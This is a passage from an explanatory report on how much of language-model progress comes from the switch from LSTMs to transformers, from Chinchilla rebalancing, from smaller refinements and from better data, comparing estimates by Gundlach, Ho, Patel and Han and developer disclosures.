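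The LSTM's single layer is the most obvious choice to criticize, since only the transformers become deeper as they grow. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for it. In their own tests, one layer clearly beat two at both the smallest and largest sizes they tried. Melis and colleagues found that one layer worked best at about 10 million parameters, and Droppo and Elibol's rule for the shape of speech LSTMs also leads to one layer.

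The vocabulary table complicates this question. The LSTM uses one table both to read tokens and to predict them, and at a width of 224 that table holds about 11.3 million numbers, while the recurrent layer has only about 0.4 million. Nearly all of the LSTM's operations therefore go into scoring the 50,257 possible next tokens. A second layer would have added less than 4% to the compute, so the fact that it didn't help is evidence for using a single layer, unless the deeper LSTM was harder to train. GNMT stacked eight layers, but used shortcut connections between them to make training possible.

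At the smallest width, nearly all the parameters in both kinds of network are in the table. The widest transformer has about 13 million parameters in its table and 16 million in the layers that process the context. The widest LSTM has only about 4% of its parameters in those layers. Part of the difference in exponents may therefore come from how the two networks were enlarged. An LSTM with a narrow table and a much wider recurrent layer, a design that some large language models of the mid-2010s used, might have scaled better. The LSTMs in this experiment had two layers of the same width as the table, so they did not test that design.

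The short truncation length also puts the LSTM at a disadvantage. Training a recurrent network means passing each error backwards through earlier steps, and developers usually stop after a fixed number of tokens to save memory. Gundlach and colleagues stopped after 32 tokens, although the passages were 128 tokens long. The LSTM could still carry information further than that, but an error at token 100 could not train it to store something at token 50. The transformer learned from the whole passage. A longer cut-off would have needed more memory and time but about the same number of operations per token, so the short one is not justified in a comparison that counts only operations.

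Gundlach and colleagues improved the LSTM by removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network to stop it from memorising a small dataset. The 2017 settings included dropout, but it is unnecessary when training on a large body of fresh text. Removing it lowered the loss of a 3.3-million-parameter LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the LSTM's fitted curve, the same improvement would take about eight times as much compute, which is as large as the transformer's whole gain at small scale. Keeping dropout would therefore have doubled the measured gain on a logarithmic scale, and any other outdated setting that remains would also inflate it.

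The choice of optimizer may have put the LSTM at a disadvantage. Gundlach and colleagues trained it with AdamW, the usual choice for transformers, but they note that most of the best earlier LSTMs used RMSProp or plain stochastic gradient descent. They also give an example of good settings being discovered late: researchers long believed that plain gradient descent was much worse than Adam for transformers, until later work with very small batches and high momentum found only a small gap. They call the undiscovered settings that might close such gaps "golden" hyperparameters. Their main defence is that their results agree with those of Porian and colleagues and of Melis and colleagues, but the agreement with Porian and colleagues concerns the transformer.

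The 128-token passages favour the LSTM. Kaplan and colleagues found that its predictions fall behind mainly later in a text, and these passages end before most of that disadvantage appears. The measured gain would probably have been larger with 1,024-token passages. The LSTM also benefited from choices informed by later research, including a modern vocabulary and a generous amount of training text for its size. Most LSTM language models before 2017 trained on much smaller datasets. Gundlach and colleagues' baseline is therefore probably better than one a laboratory would have built in 2012, though it may be worse than the best possible LSTM.

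Newer recurrent networks perform much better than this baseline suggests. The xLSTM is a 2024 redesign of the LSTM by a group that includes Sepp Hochreiter. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares it with transformers, using the best model size and amount of text for each compute budget, and reports that the xLSTM performs better at the same compute. The best xLSTM has more parameters than the best transformer and trains on a similar number of tokens, so it must use fewer operations per parameter for each token. Gundlach and colleagues excluded designs from after 2018 because they wanted to measure historical progress, so the exponent gap they found applies to the classic LSTM and may not hold for recurrent networks in general.

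## How much of algorithmic progress is credited to architecture

Calculating an improvement's share of algorithmic progress requires the total compute-equivalent gain from all the improvements of the period. Ho and colleagues estimated that total from the trend in published results, without measuring the individual improvements. Gundlach and colleagues instead estimated the gain from each major change and multiplied the estimates, which gave a total of 3,360 for 2012 to 2023. On a log scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of that total, compared with 23% in Ho and colleagues' study.

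### How the 3,360 divides

The total has three factors, all at the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

| Improvement | Gain | Base-10 logarithm | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to "Kaplan" transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else counted | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The 352 is the gain extrapolated from the scaling experiments. The first two gains grow with compute and together make up the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues credit to scale-dependent improvements. Not all of that 88% comes from architecture, because it includes Chinchilla rebalancing, which changes how developers divide a budget between model size and training text but doesn't change the network.

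The transformer's share of algorithmic progress is much steadier than the total. Revising the study cut the total from 6,930 to 3,360 but lowered the transformer's share only from 74% to 72%. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% moves the total between 485 and 35,860. If that whole change comes from the transformer's gain, its share stays between 64% and 78%, because an error in the gain moves the total in the same direction.

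The choice of baseline matters about as much. The factor of 3.7 comes from correcting a poor balance between model size and training text, a problem that the "Kaplan" transformer had and the LSTMs did not. Counting it as part of the switch to transformers raises the gain to a factor of about 1,300, which is 88% of the total on a log scale. The 88% figure is better for judging how much the change of network helped, while the 72% figure is better for tracing what developers did.

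The remaining 2.6 appears to be the product of 1.33 for four refinements of the transformer and 2 for mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only a few of many feed-forward networks. Apart from the rebalancing, then, almost all of the 3,360 comes from architecture. The total includes no gain from better training data, so the 72% share doesn't show how architecture compares with data.

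### Chinchilla rebalancing

With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 that model size grow as compute to the power 0.73, and text as compute to the power 0.27. With 100 times the compute, a developer following this rule would train a model 29 times larger on only 3.5 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the question again with more than 400 transformers in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, and concluded that model size and text should grow equally, by a factor of 10 each in this example.

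DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, about one token per parameter. It used a similar amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a loss equation with separate terms for model size and amount of training text. By this equation, Gopher's loss is about 0.27 nats above the irreducible part, with 0.05 due to its limited size and 0.22 due to its limited training text. Making Gopher larger could therefore remove at most a fifth of this excess loss. The equation also predicts that a model with size and text well balanced would reach Gopher's loss with about a third of the compute, a compute-equivalent gain of 3.

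The gain grows with scale because the old rule splits larger budgets more unevenly. Once the text term dominates, loss under the old rule falls as compute to the power 0.27 × 0.285, or 0.077. Under the balanced rule the exponent is 0.155, twice as large. The gain then grows roughly as the square root of compute, tenfold for every hundredfold increase. The two rules agree only at about 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP in Gundlach and colleagues' formula, where the gain is 1. Below that, the old rule gives models that are slightly too small.

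Ho and colleagues made a separate estimate in 2024. For each compute budget, they took the lowest loss possible under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law and calculated how much compute the newer law needs to reach the same loss. The newer law reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and 4 for models the size of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, which took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. In Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, the saving grows faster with scale, because they assume that the newer law holds at every scale and that developers only divided their budgets badly between parameters and training data. Their factor is already 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the first version of their paper put it at nearly 10 for the budgets of 2025. Both estimates assume that developers followed Kaplan and colleagues' rule, which is roughly right, since GPT-3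 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter and PaLM on 1.44.

Nobody corrected the rule for two years. Later studies cited by Gundlach and colleagues attribute the error to the small size of the models in the 2020 experiments, parameter counts that left out the vocabulary table, and a fixed-length warm-up at the start of training. The 2026 essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* adds that the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and that finding it required many expensive runs. Its author has no experience training language models, but both points are consistent with a gain close to 1 at small scale.

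The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is approximate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as a calibration from real training runs, not a result that follows cleanly from the fitted constants. For a model with Gopher's loss, those constants give an optimum of about 50 tokens per parameter. The survey also notes that the rule minimizes loss only for a fixed training budget. A developer who expects to run a model billions of times may prefer a smaller one trained on far more text.

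### What the smaller changes added

To measure the refinements that followed the original transformer, Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations, replacing one component at a time and recording how much worse the network became. They started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. They tried at least three learning rates for each version and compared how much compute the versions needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them achieved.

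| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer | Normalization after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary positions | Sinusoidal positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05 |

Normalization rescales the vectors inside the network to keep training stable, and RMSNorm is a simpler version. Rotary positions mark word order by rotating the query and key vectors, whereas the 2017 transformer added sine waves to the token vectors. SwiGLU and GeLU are activation functions, the non-linear steps in the feed-forward part. AdamW and stochastic gradient descent are optimizers.

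All of these gains are below 2x, and several probably depend on the test conditions. Gundlach and colleagues expect the gain from rotary positions to change with passage length, and their passages had only 128 tokens. The 1.67x gain from AdamW comes from a test with small batches and high momentum, which suit plain gradient descent. They found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with plain gradient descent at batch sizes above 128. Training runs split over thousands of chips need much larger batches, so their gain from AdamW is larger than 1.67x.

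Some components may also matter in ways that compute at equal loss doesn't measure. RMSNorm and the newer schedules saved few operations, but Gundlach and colleagues credit them with making training more stable and reliable. Comparing two successful runs leaves out the compute wasted on runs that collapse partway through.

### Gains that do not multiply

If the gains in the table were independent, their product would be the gain from using them all. The modern transformer differs from the older-style one in four of the changes: the activation function, the position method, the normalization and the schedule. The product of their separate gains is 3.55, but Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of only 1.33 when they trained both complete networks. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the product is 21.7 and the measured gain is 7.9.

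They explain the shortfall with a car analogy. A Model T engine would perform even worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Ablations create the same mismatch by putting one old component into a network whose other parts were chosen to work with the new one, which makes the new component look more valuable than it was. How well an optimizer works also depends on the rest of the network. For example, most of the best LSTMs did not use Adam.

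The second comparison adds little evidence to the first, because nearly all of its shortfall comes from the same four refinements. Dividing 21.7 by 3.55 gives about 6.1 for the step from the LSTM to the older-style transformer, and multiplying that by the measured 1.33 gives about 8, almost exactly the observed gain.

Part of that shortfall may come from how they measured it. The ablation gains come from individual training runs, but the 1.33 comes from power laws fitted to many runs. Gundlach and colleagues note that individual runs would give 2.7 for the four refinements and 5.9 for the whole path from the LSTM. The 2.7 is much closer to the predicted 3.55. It is also the more direct measurement, because the fits use only points above 10^16 FLOP and the networks reach a loss of 5.3 with less compute than that. The gains probably overlap, but less than comparing 3.55 with 1.33 suggests.

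Developers now routinely test for such overlaps. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a "ladder" of increasingly large models on which a developer tried every proposed change to the training recipe, the data or the numerical format. At each size, the team calculated how much compute the baseline would need to match the changed model. The trend across sizes shows whether a gain will survive in the final run. The team says the method helped it find interactions between changes early. It also rebuilt the baseline regularly to measure each new change against the current recipe. Nobody has a comparable record for 2012 to 2023.

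### Tests on models of 50 and 110 million parameters

Sanderson and colleagues ran their own tests on larger copies of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained every version for 50,000 steps on web pages. The gain is the number of steps the plain network took divided by the number the changed network needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
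|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary positions | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention performs the same operations in an order that suits the chip's memory, so a gain near 1 is expected. It still cut training time by factors of 1.3 and 1.5. The last two methods reduce the memory or the number of comparisons that attention needs.

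These gains multiply almost perfectly. The product of the first three is 3.65 for the smaller network and 1.92 for the larger one, compared with combined gains of 3.48 and 1.80. Since FlashAttention barely affects the loss, the result concerns only two changes, which can be independent even if four others are not. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that overlap is generally as severe as Gundlach and colleagues' 1.33 implies.

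Sanderson and colleagues class the first three changes as compute-independent, meaning they help at every scale. Their results fit that label poorly, because the combined gain fell by almost half when the network doubled in size. They stopped each run after 50,000 of the about 600,000 steps that full training takes, so the gains may mostly reflect faster learning early on.

The two attention methods followed the opposite pattern, and the published gains probably understate it. At 110 million parameters, both reached a lower loss than the plain network, which means a gain of at least 1 by the paper's definition, but the table gives 0.93 and 0.96. Two model sizes are too few to show how either gain changes at the scale of a commercial model.

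*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), written by a co-author of the study, estimates that compute-dependent changes account for perhaps 99% of historical gains. The study's own literature survey lists gains of 20- to 50-fold for the transformer, 7- to 11-fold for mixture of experts, 4.8- to 7-fold for sparse attention, and 1.7-fold each for rotary positions and layer normalization. If these gains multiply, the first three, which are compute-dependent, make up only 86% to 89% of the total on a log scale, close to Gundlach and colleagues' 88%. The transformer alone makes up only about 40%, because this list gives far more credit to mixture of experts.

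### Borrowed and missing gains

Gundlach and colleagues did not train any mixture-of-experts models, which are hard to build and measure at small scale. They took an upper limit of 2x from other papers, several of which compared such models with ordinary ones at equal numbers of operations. Sanderson and colleagues use 7x, from the training speed-up reported for Switch Transformer, and 11x, from comparing DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million GPU hours to train, with Meta's Llama 3.1, which performed no better and took 30.8 million on faster chips. The 11x includes the effect of every other difference between the two companies' methods and data, so it is almost certainly too high. Replacing the 2x in the total with 7x or even 11x would lower the transformer's share only from 72% to 63% or 60%.

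The first version of the study also included a gain of about 1.6× for better tokenizers in its small-scale total, citing a paper in which poor tokenization raised training cost by 68%. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objects that this figure compares good practice with using a tokenizer built from English text on many languages, which no competent developer would do. The revised study leaves tokenizers out of its main total because the evidence is uncertain and perplexity depends on the tokenizer.

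Gundlach and colleagues took a factor of 3 for data from other work, roughly the spread in training efficiency between common web text datasets, but left it out of their total of 3,360. Including data and tokenizers would multiply the total by 4.8, to about 16,000, and reduce the transformer's share to about 60%.

The accounting also omits methods that let models read very long texts. The essay describes these as important but hard to express as an efficiency gain, and its author guesses that everything beyond the transformer and its correct scaling has together given about a tenfold improvement since 2018. That guess covers a longer period than the 2.6 figure and assumes a larger gain from mixture of experts, so the two are not far apart once those differences are considered.

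### The share at smaller budgets

The transformer's share depends on the compute budget at which it is measured. The shares below are calculated from Gundlach and colleagues' gains, using their assumption that the factor of 2.6 is the same at every scale. The first column uses a loss of 5.3, which a transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP.

| | About 10^15 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP (2017) | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP (2023) |
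|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to older-style transformer | 5.9 | 77 | 352 |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | none | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| Everything else counted | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Total | 15 | 200 | 3,360 |
| Transformer's log share | 65% | 82% | 72% |
| Share if data and tokenizers add 4.8-fold | 41% | 63% | 60% |

Architecture's share rises from the smallest scale to 2017 budgets because the transformer's gain grows while the other gains stay constant. The share then falls, even though the transformer's gain keeps growing, because the correction for badly balanced models starts to account for part of the progress. In the first version of the study, the share fell further, to 68% at 2025 budgets.

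The figures in the smallest-scale column are the least certain. Using gains from individual runs instead of fitted curves, the switch from the LSTM to the older-style transformer gives a gain of only 5.9/2.7, or 2.2, and its share drops from 65% to 32%. At that scale, later refinements to the transformer gave a slightly larger gain, 2.7, than the switch itself.

### From 23% to 72%

Ho and colleagues divide a gain of 9.6 by a total of about 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues divide 352 by 3,360. Swapping the numbers shows which one causes the disagreement:

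| | Total of 22,000 | Total of 3,360 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer's gain 9.6 | 23% | 28% |
| Transformer's gain 352 | 59% | 72% |

Changing the total moves the share by at most 14 percentage points, while changing the gain moves it by at least 36. This is because the logarithms of the two totals, 4.3 and 3.5, are proportionally closer than those of the two gains, 1.0 and 2.5. Holding the LSTM's budget fixed instead of the transformer's doesn't remove the difference, since the scaling experiments then give a gain of 234, which is still 55% of the 22,000 total on a log scale.

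The 28% is inconsistent because it compares a transformer gain of 9.6 with a total of 3,360, which was calculated using a gain of 352. With 9.6 in both places, the total would be 9.6 × 3.7 × 2.6, or about 92, and the transformer's share would be 50%. Adding up the individual improvements therefore gives the transformer about half the credit, even with Ho and colleagues' own estimate of its gain.

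At the lower share of 23%, the transformer contributed a factor of 9.6 to the 22,000-fold gain, so everything else must have contributed about 2,300. The rebalancing, the refinements and mixture of experts contribute about 10, and the borrowed allowances for data and tokenizers raise that to 46. No study has found the remaining factor of 50 in separate improvements. If the transformer contributed a factor of 352, everything else needs to contribute only 62, which is close to 46.

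That near-match is only weak evidence for the larger gain, because both numbers behind it are so uncertain. The gain of 352 comes from curves extended several orders of magnitude beyond the data, and if Whitfill is right about selection bias, the total of 22,000 may be far too high. If the true total were 1,000, for example, a transformer gain of 9.6 would leave a factor of 104 for everything else, and the known improvements would come within a factor of about two of that.

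## Better data against better model recipes since 2019

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their networks on the same web text, so they could not measure the contribution of better text and borrowed a factor of 3 for it from other work. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured it directly by comparing public datasets and public model recipes from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data was worth a 12.0-fold increase in training compute, and better recipes a 3.7-fold increase. Every recipe in the comparison was already a transformer, so the 3.7 excludes the gain from the transformer itself, to which Gundlach and colleagues credit a large share of progress.

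### Why loss cannot rank training datasets

The scaling experiments compare networks by their loss on a fixed text, which works when all the networks were trained on the same data. When the training data differ, the loss also depends on how closely each dataset resembles the test text.

Suppose a model has learned its training data perfectly, so that its predictions match the frequencies Q in that data. The test text has frequencies P. The model's loss on the test text is then:

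loss = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

H(P) is the irreducible loss of the test text. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when Q and P are identical and grows as they move apart. For example, suppose the test text uses the spelling "colour" 90% of the time and "color" 10% of the time. A model trained on text with the same habit has an average loss of 0.33 nats on that choice, while a model trained on text that splits evenly between the two has a loss of 0.69. The second loss is about twice as high only because the training texts differ in spelling, so the gap can't be used to judge which dataset taught its model more about anything else.

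Testing each model on held-out text from its own dataset doesn't solve the problem, because H(P) differs between datasets. Menus and legal notices that recur on thousands of web pages are very easy to predict, so a dataset that leaves them out has a higher loss per token, even if the model trained on it is better.

Patel and Han therefore scored their models on OLMES, a standard evaluation that combines ten relatively easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. These scores are noisier than loss, so they trained with several random seeds, which set a network's starting values.

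The choice of test questions still affects the result. Some recent datasets come from filters trained to select text that improves a model's test scores. If those tests resemble OLMES, part of the measured gain from data comes from selecting text that suits the questions. Researchers usually tune architectures and optimizers to lower loss, which may help less with multiple-choice questions.

### Yearly recipes crossed with yearly datasets

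For each year, Patel and Han took a newly published open recipe that combined the publicly known improvements in architecture, optimizer, initialization, learning-rate schedule and other settings. They paired these recipes with public datasets from each year and trained the combinations with several amounts of compute, up to 10^19 FLOP. Because the combinations include 2019 recipes with 2025 data and 2025 recipes with 2019 data, they separate improvements in recipes from improvements in data, which historically arrived together.

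The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open language model. The earliest dataset is OpenWebText, an imitation of GPT-2's training set. It contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, with duplicates removed. Later datasets draw on scrapes of the whole web. By 2025, collections such as Ultra-FineWeb also used trained classifiers to choose which pages to keep.

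At 10^19 FLOP, better data gives a 12.0-fold gain and better model recipes a 3.7-fold gain, so the data gain is 3.24 times as large. If the two multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. On a log scale, data accounts for 66% of the total and model recipes for 34%. The 3.7-fold model gain is unrelated to the identical figure that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for Chinchilla rebalancing at 2023 budgets.

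Patel and Han also compared the combinations at a smaller budget, 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, and concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. A linear model that simply adds an effect for the recipe and an effect for the dataset explains 88% of the variance in OLMES scores. Additive effects on the score imply multiplicative gains in compute, provided that the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute:

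score = k × ln C + m + d

Here m is the recipe's contribution and d is the dataset's. For any recipe, an improvement of d has the same effect as multiplying the compute C by e^(d/k).

However, a high percentage of explained variance is weaker evidence that data and recipe effects are independent than it seems. In an invented example, the old recipe scores 30 on old data and 42 on new data, while the new recipe scores 36 and 54. New data adds 12 points with the old recipe and 18 with the new one, so its effect is 50% larger with the new recipe. An additive model still explains 97% of the variance in these four scores. The remaining 12% in Patel and Han's experiment could be random noise or a substantial interaction, and it isn't possible to tell which from the 88% alone.

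### A similar split from the cost of matching GPT-2

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reaches a similar split with a much rougher method. In early 2019, OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 training GPT-2. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open project, matched GPT-2's score on CORE, a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks from the DCLM benchmark suite, for $73. The essay suggests that this roughly 600-fold drop in cost could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software that uses the chips more fully, and 8 from better data.

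Those four factors are guesses that happen to multiply to 600, so they can't confirm Patel and Han's measurements. The direct evidence is the total and the difference in training text. GPT-2 was trained on pages linked on Reddit, and nanochat on FineWeb-Edu, a carefully selected collection of educational material.

Both comparisons suggest that the factor of 3 Gundlach and colleagues borrowed for data is too low, at least for performance on questions. That factor came from the spread between common web datasets, which is narrower than the gap between OpenWebText and the best collections of 2025. A gain of 3.7 on the model side is consistent with the small gains Gundlach and colleagues measured for individual components introduced after 2017.

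### How the split might change with scale

Patel and Han warn that better data may help larger models less. A small model has so little capacity that learning from poor text displaces something useful, but a large model has room to learn from mediocre text too. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, which a large model would have to train on many times. They cite evidence that dozens of passes through a small, clean dataset work worse than fewer passes through a larger one of lower average quality.

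The problem is more serious for the largest commercial models. Patel and Han say that developers use up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter to keep models cheap to run, both for users and during later training.

The amount of text available could push the result in the other direction. At 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10^19 FLOP suits a model of about 290 million parameters trained on 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText has that much text without repetition, so the 12.0-fold gain at this budget probably comes mainly from the quality of the text. At 10^22 FLOP, the same ratio requires about 180 billion tokens, or 20 passes through OpenWebText. The 2019 dataset would then be too small as well as lower in quality, which would add to the advantage of newer, larger collections. A large, lightly filtered collection might therefore do best at high budgets, even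 if a strictly filtered one does best at 10^19 FLOP.

The model gain may also be larger than 3.7 at scale. Patel and Han argue that model research has mainly made it possible to use more compute, by keeping very large training runs stable and within memory limits. They give mixture of experts, cheaper forms of attention, better normalization and FlashAttention as examples. A change that stops a run from collapsing at 10^25 FLOP might have no measurable benefit at 10^19. The transformer's ability to train on all positions at once is an older example of a change that makes more compute usable, and counting operations misses that benefit too.

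The comparison covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems or giving good answers.

### Why these gains cannot be multiplied by the transformer's

The factors 12.0 and 3.7 should not be multiplied by 352, Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers. Multiplying all three would treat 12.0 and 3.7 as progress since 2019, with the transformer coming just before. The product would be about 15,600, close to the 22,000-fold total that Ho and colleagues estimated from published models, and the transformer's log share of that product would be 61%.

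The 352 is an estimate for 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, more than a thousand times the budget at which Patel and Han measured their gains. At 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate the transformer's gain at 77. Using a smaller transformer gain would fix only part of the mismatch, because the other two factors probably also change with scale, by unknown amounts.

The factors also measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues asked how much compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer's loss on web text, while Patel and Han compared scores on OLMES questions. Equal loss does not guarantee equal scores. In Tay and colleagues' experiments, the gap between transformers and convolutional networks on a language-understanding benchmark widened considerably as the models grew. An LSTM that matches a transformer's loss might likewise score lower on OLMES, and the gain measured by scores would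 then be larger than the gain measured by loss.

The estimates also cover different periods. The estimate of 352 ends with a transformer close to the 2017 design, whereas Patel and Han begin with GPT-2 in 2019, which already had normalization before each layer. Multiplying the factors leaves out that improvement and any progress in data between 2012 and 2019. No one has shown that an LSTM would also gain 12-fold from the same change of data. Its fixed-size memory might make it less able to use long, well-written documents, or it might benefit more from filtering because it has less capacity to waste.

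The starting year largely determines whether data or model recipes appear to have contributed more. The data gain is 3.24 times the model gain, so if Patel and Han had started from an LSTM, a transformer gain above 3.24 on their questions would have put model recipes ahead, unless data had also improved greatly before 2019. Nearly all published estimates of the transformer's gain are above 3.24, starting at about 7. The finding that progress came mostly from data therefore applies to improvements made to the transformer and doesn't measure the gain from the transformer itself.

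### The sixfold-a-year estimate

Patel and Han used public recipes and modest budgets. Estimates for the most capable models instead rely on published test scores or on what developers disclose about their training. These estimates divide progress between algorithms and compute, but none isolates the effect of architecture.

The most detailed estimate is in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where Ho and colleagues relate their combined capability score C_m to training compute F:

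C_m = k × ln F + b

The slope k is the amount of capability gained from more compute, and b is the quality of everything else. To estimate k, they looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained at several sizes with one set of algorithms and data. The average was 0.168. They then used it to calculate b for other models and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The yearly gain in efficiency is therefore:

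e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

In other words, the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. The central estimate hides a wide range, because the three families give very different slopes:

| Family used for the slope | k | Yearly efficiency gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 (2–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 (1–10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 (7–50) |

The estimates range from no gain to 50-fold a year. Ho and colleagues distrust the high result from LLaMA 3.1 but found no good reason to exclude it. They also repeated the analysis with distilled models, which learn from the output of a stronger model, and got about fivefold. When they followed the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones, the estimate rose to about ninefold.

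The same numbers give a rough split between algorithms and compute. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 points a year, and improvements in b account for 0.297 of that, or 54%. Estimates of those improvements range from 0.1 to 0.5 points a year, so the share could be anywhere from 18% to 91%. The central estimate of 54% is somewhat higher than the 42% for algorithms implied by the 2024 study of published language models.

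The quantity b covers far more than architecture. Models within each LLaMA family share the same algorithms and data, so a change in either between families can raise b. Reinforcement learning also raises it, and Ho and colleagues think their data show the effect of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The models in their published ranking, from GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 to GPT-5, appeared years after the switch to transformers, so the sixfold rate excludes the one-time gain from replacing the LSTM.

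A change of architecture could alter the slope k as well as b. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer had a steeper curve than the LSTM. Ho and colleagues point out that a change in k would make the rate of progress depend on the compute budget, but they had too little data to test this and assumed a constant slope.

Sixfold a year is much faster than the 1.9-fold a year implied by Patel and Han's two gains, though 1.9-fold is within the lower end of Ho and colleagues' range. Part of the difference must come from reinforcement learning and unpublished methods and data, which only the estimate for the most capable models includes.

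### What Anthropic reports

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives algorithms a larger role. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling study and now chief science officer of Anthropic, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of those models were the most capable available when they were released. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

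Much of this algorithmic progress happens after pretraining. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan reports almost identical pretraining losses for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, but scores of 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The article attributes such gains to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored lower on the same index, 137 against 149. These gains count as algorithmic progress in the sixfold estimate, but experiments on pretraining loss, including every comparison of LSTMs with transformers, can't detect them.

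Kaplan also says that outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute have usually been too high. Such errors would affect any study that uses public estimates. In Ho and colleagues' equation, overstating a model's compute lowers its b. If analysts had overestimated the compute of the latest models threefold but correctly estimated that of models two years older, the equation would understate the efficiency gain over those two years by a factor of three, or about 1.7 a year.

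Anthropic may also be an example of one kind of selection bias that Whitfill described, in which teams with better methods spend less. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than other developers, though he acknowledged that it cannot see their data. If he is right, comparisons across companies would overstate the average rate of algorithmic progress.

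### What OpenAI reports

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the pretraining loss of successive OpenAI models on held-out code from the company's software. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

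Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to AI systems automating the work. He gives no figures for the split between research and compute.

Loss is a flawed way to rank datasets because a model trained on more code will predict OpenAI's code better, whatever its architecture. Pachocki acknowledges that predicting code is a poor measure of the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. He also warns that losses are hard to compare across companies, because each uses its own test text and mixture of training data.

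Changes in the tokenizer also make losses hard to compare. OpenAI changed its vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that the published curve may not correct for this. If a passage takes 1,000 tokens in the old vocabulary and 900 in the new one, two models that predict it equally well, each with a total loss of 900 nats, would have per-token losses of 0.90 and 1.00 respectively.

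Even a consistent series of losses would be hard to convert into compute, because the irreducible loss on OpenAI's code is unknown. The conversion below covers the fall from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76, the level at which Pachocki says OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. It uses an invented exponent of 0.1 and two invented values for the irreducible loss.

| Assumed irreducible loss | Loss above it, before and after | Equivalent increase in compute |
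|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.61 to 0.46 | 17-fold |
| 0.6 | 0.31 to 0.16 | 750-fold |

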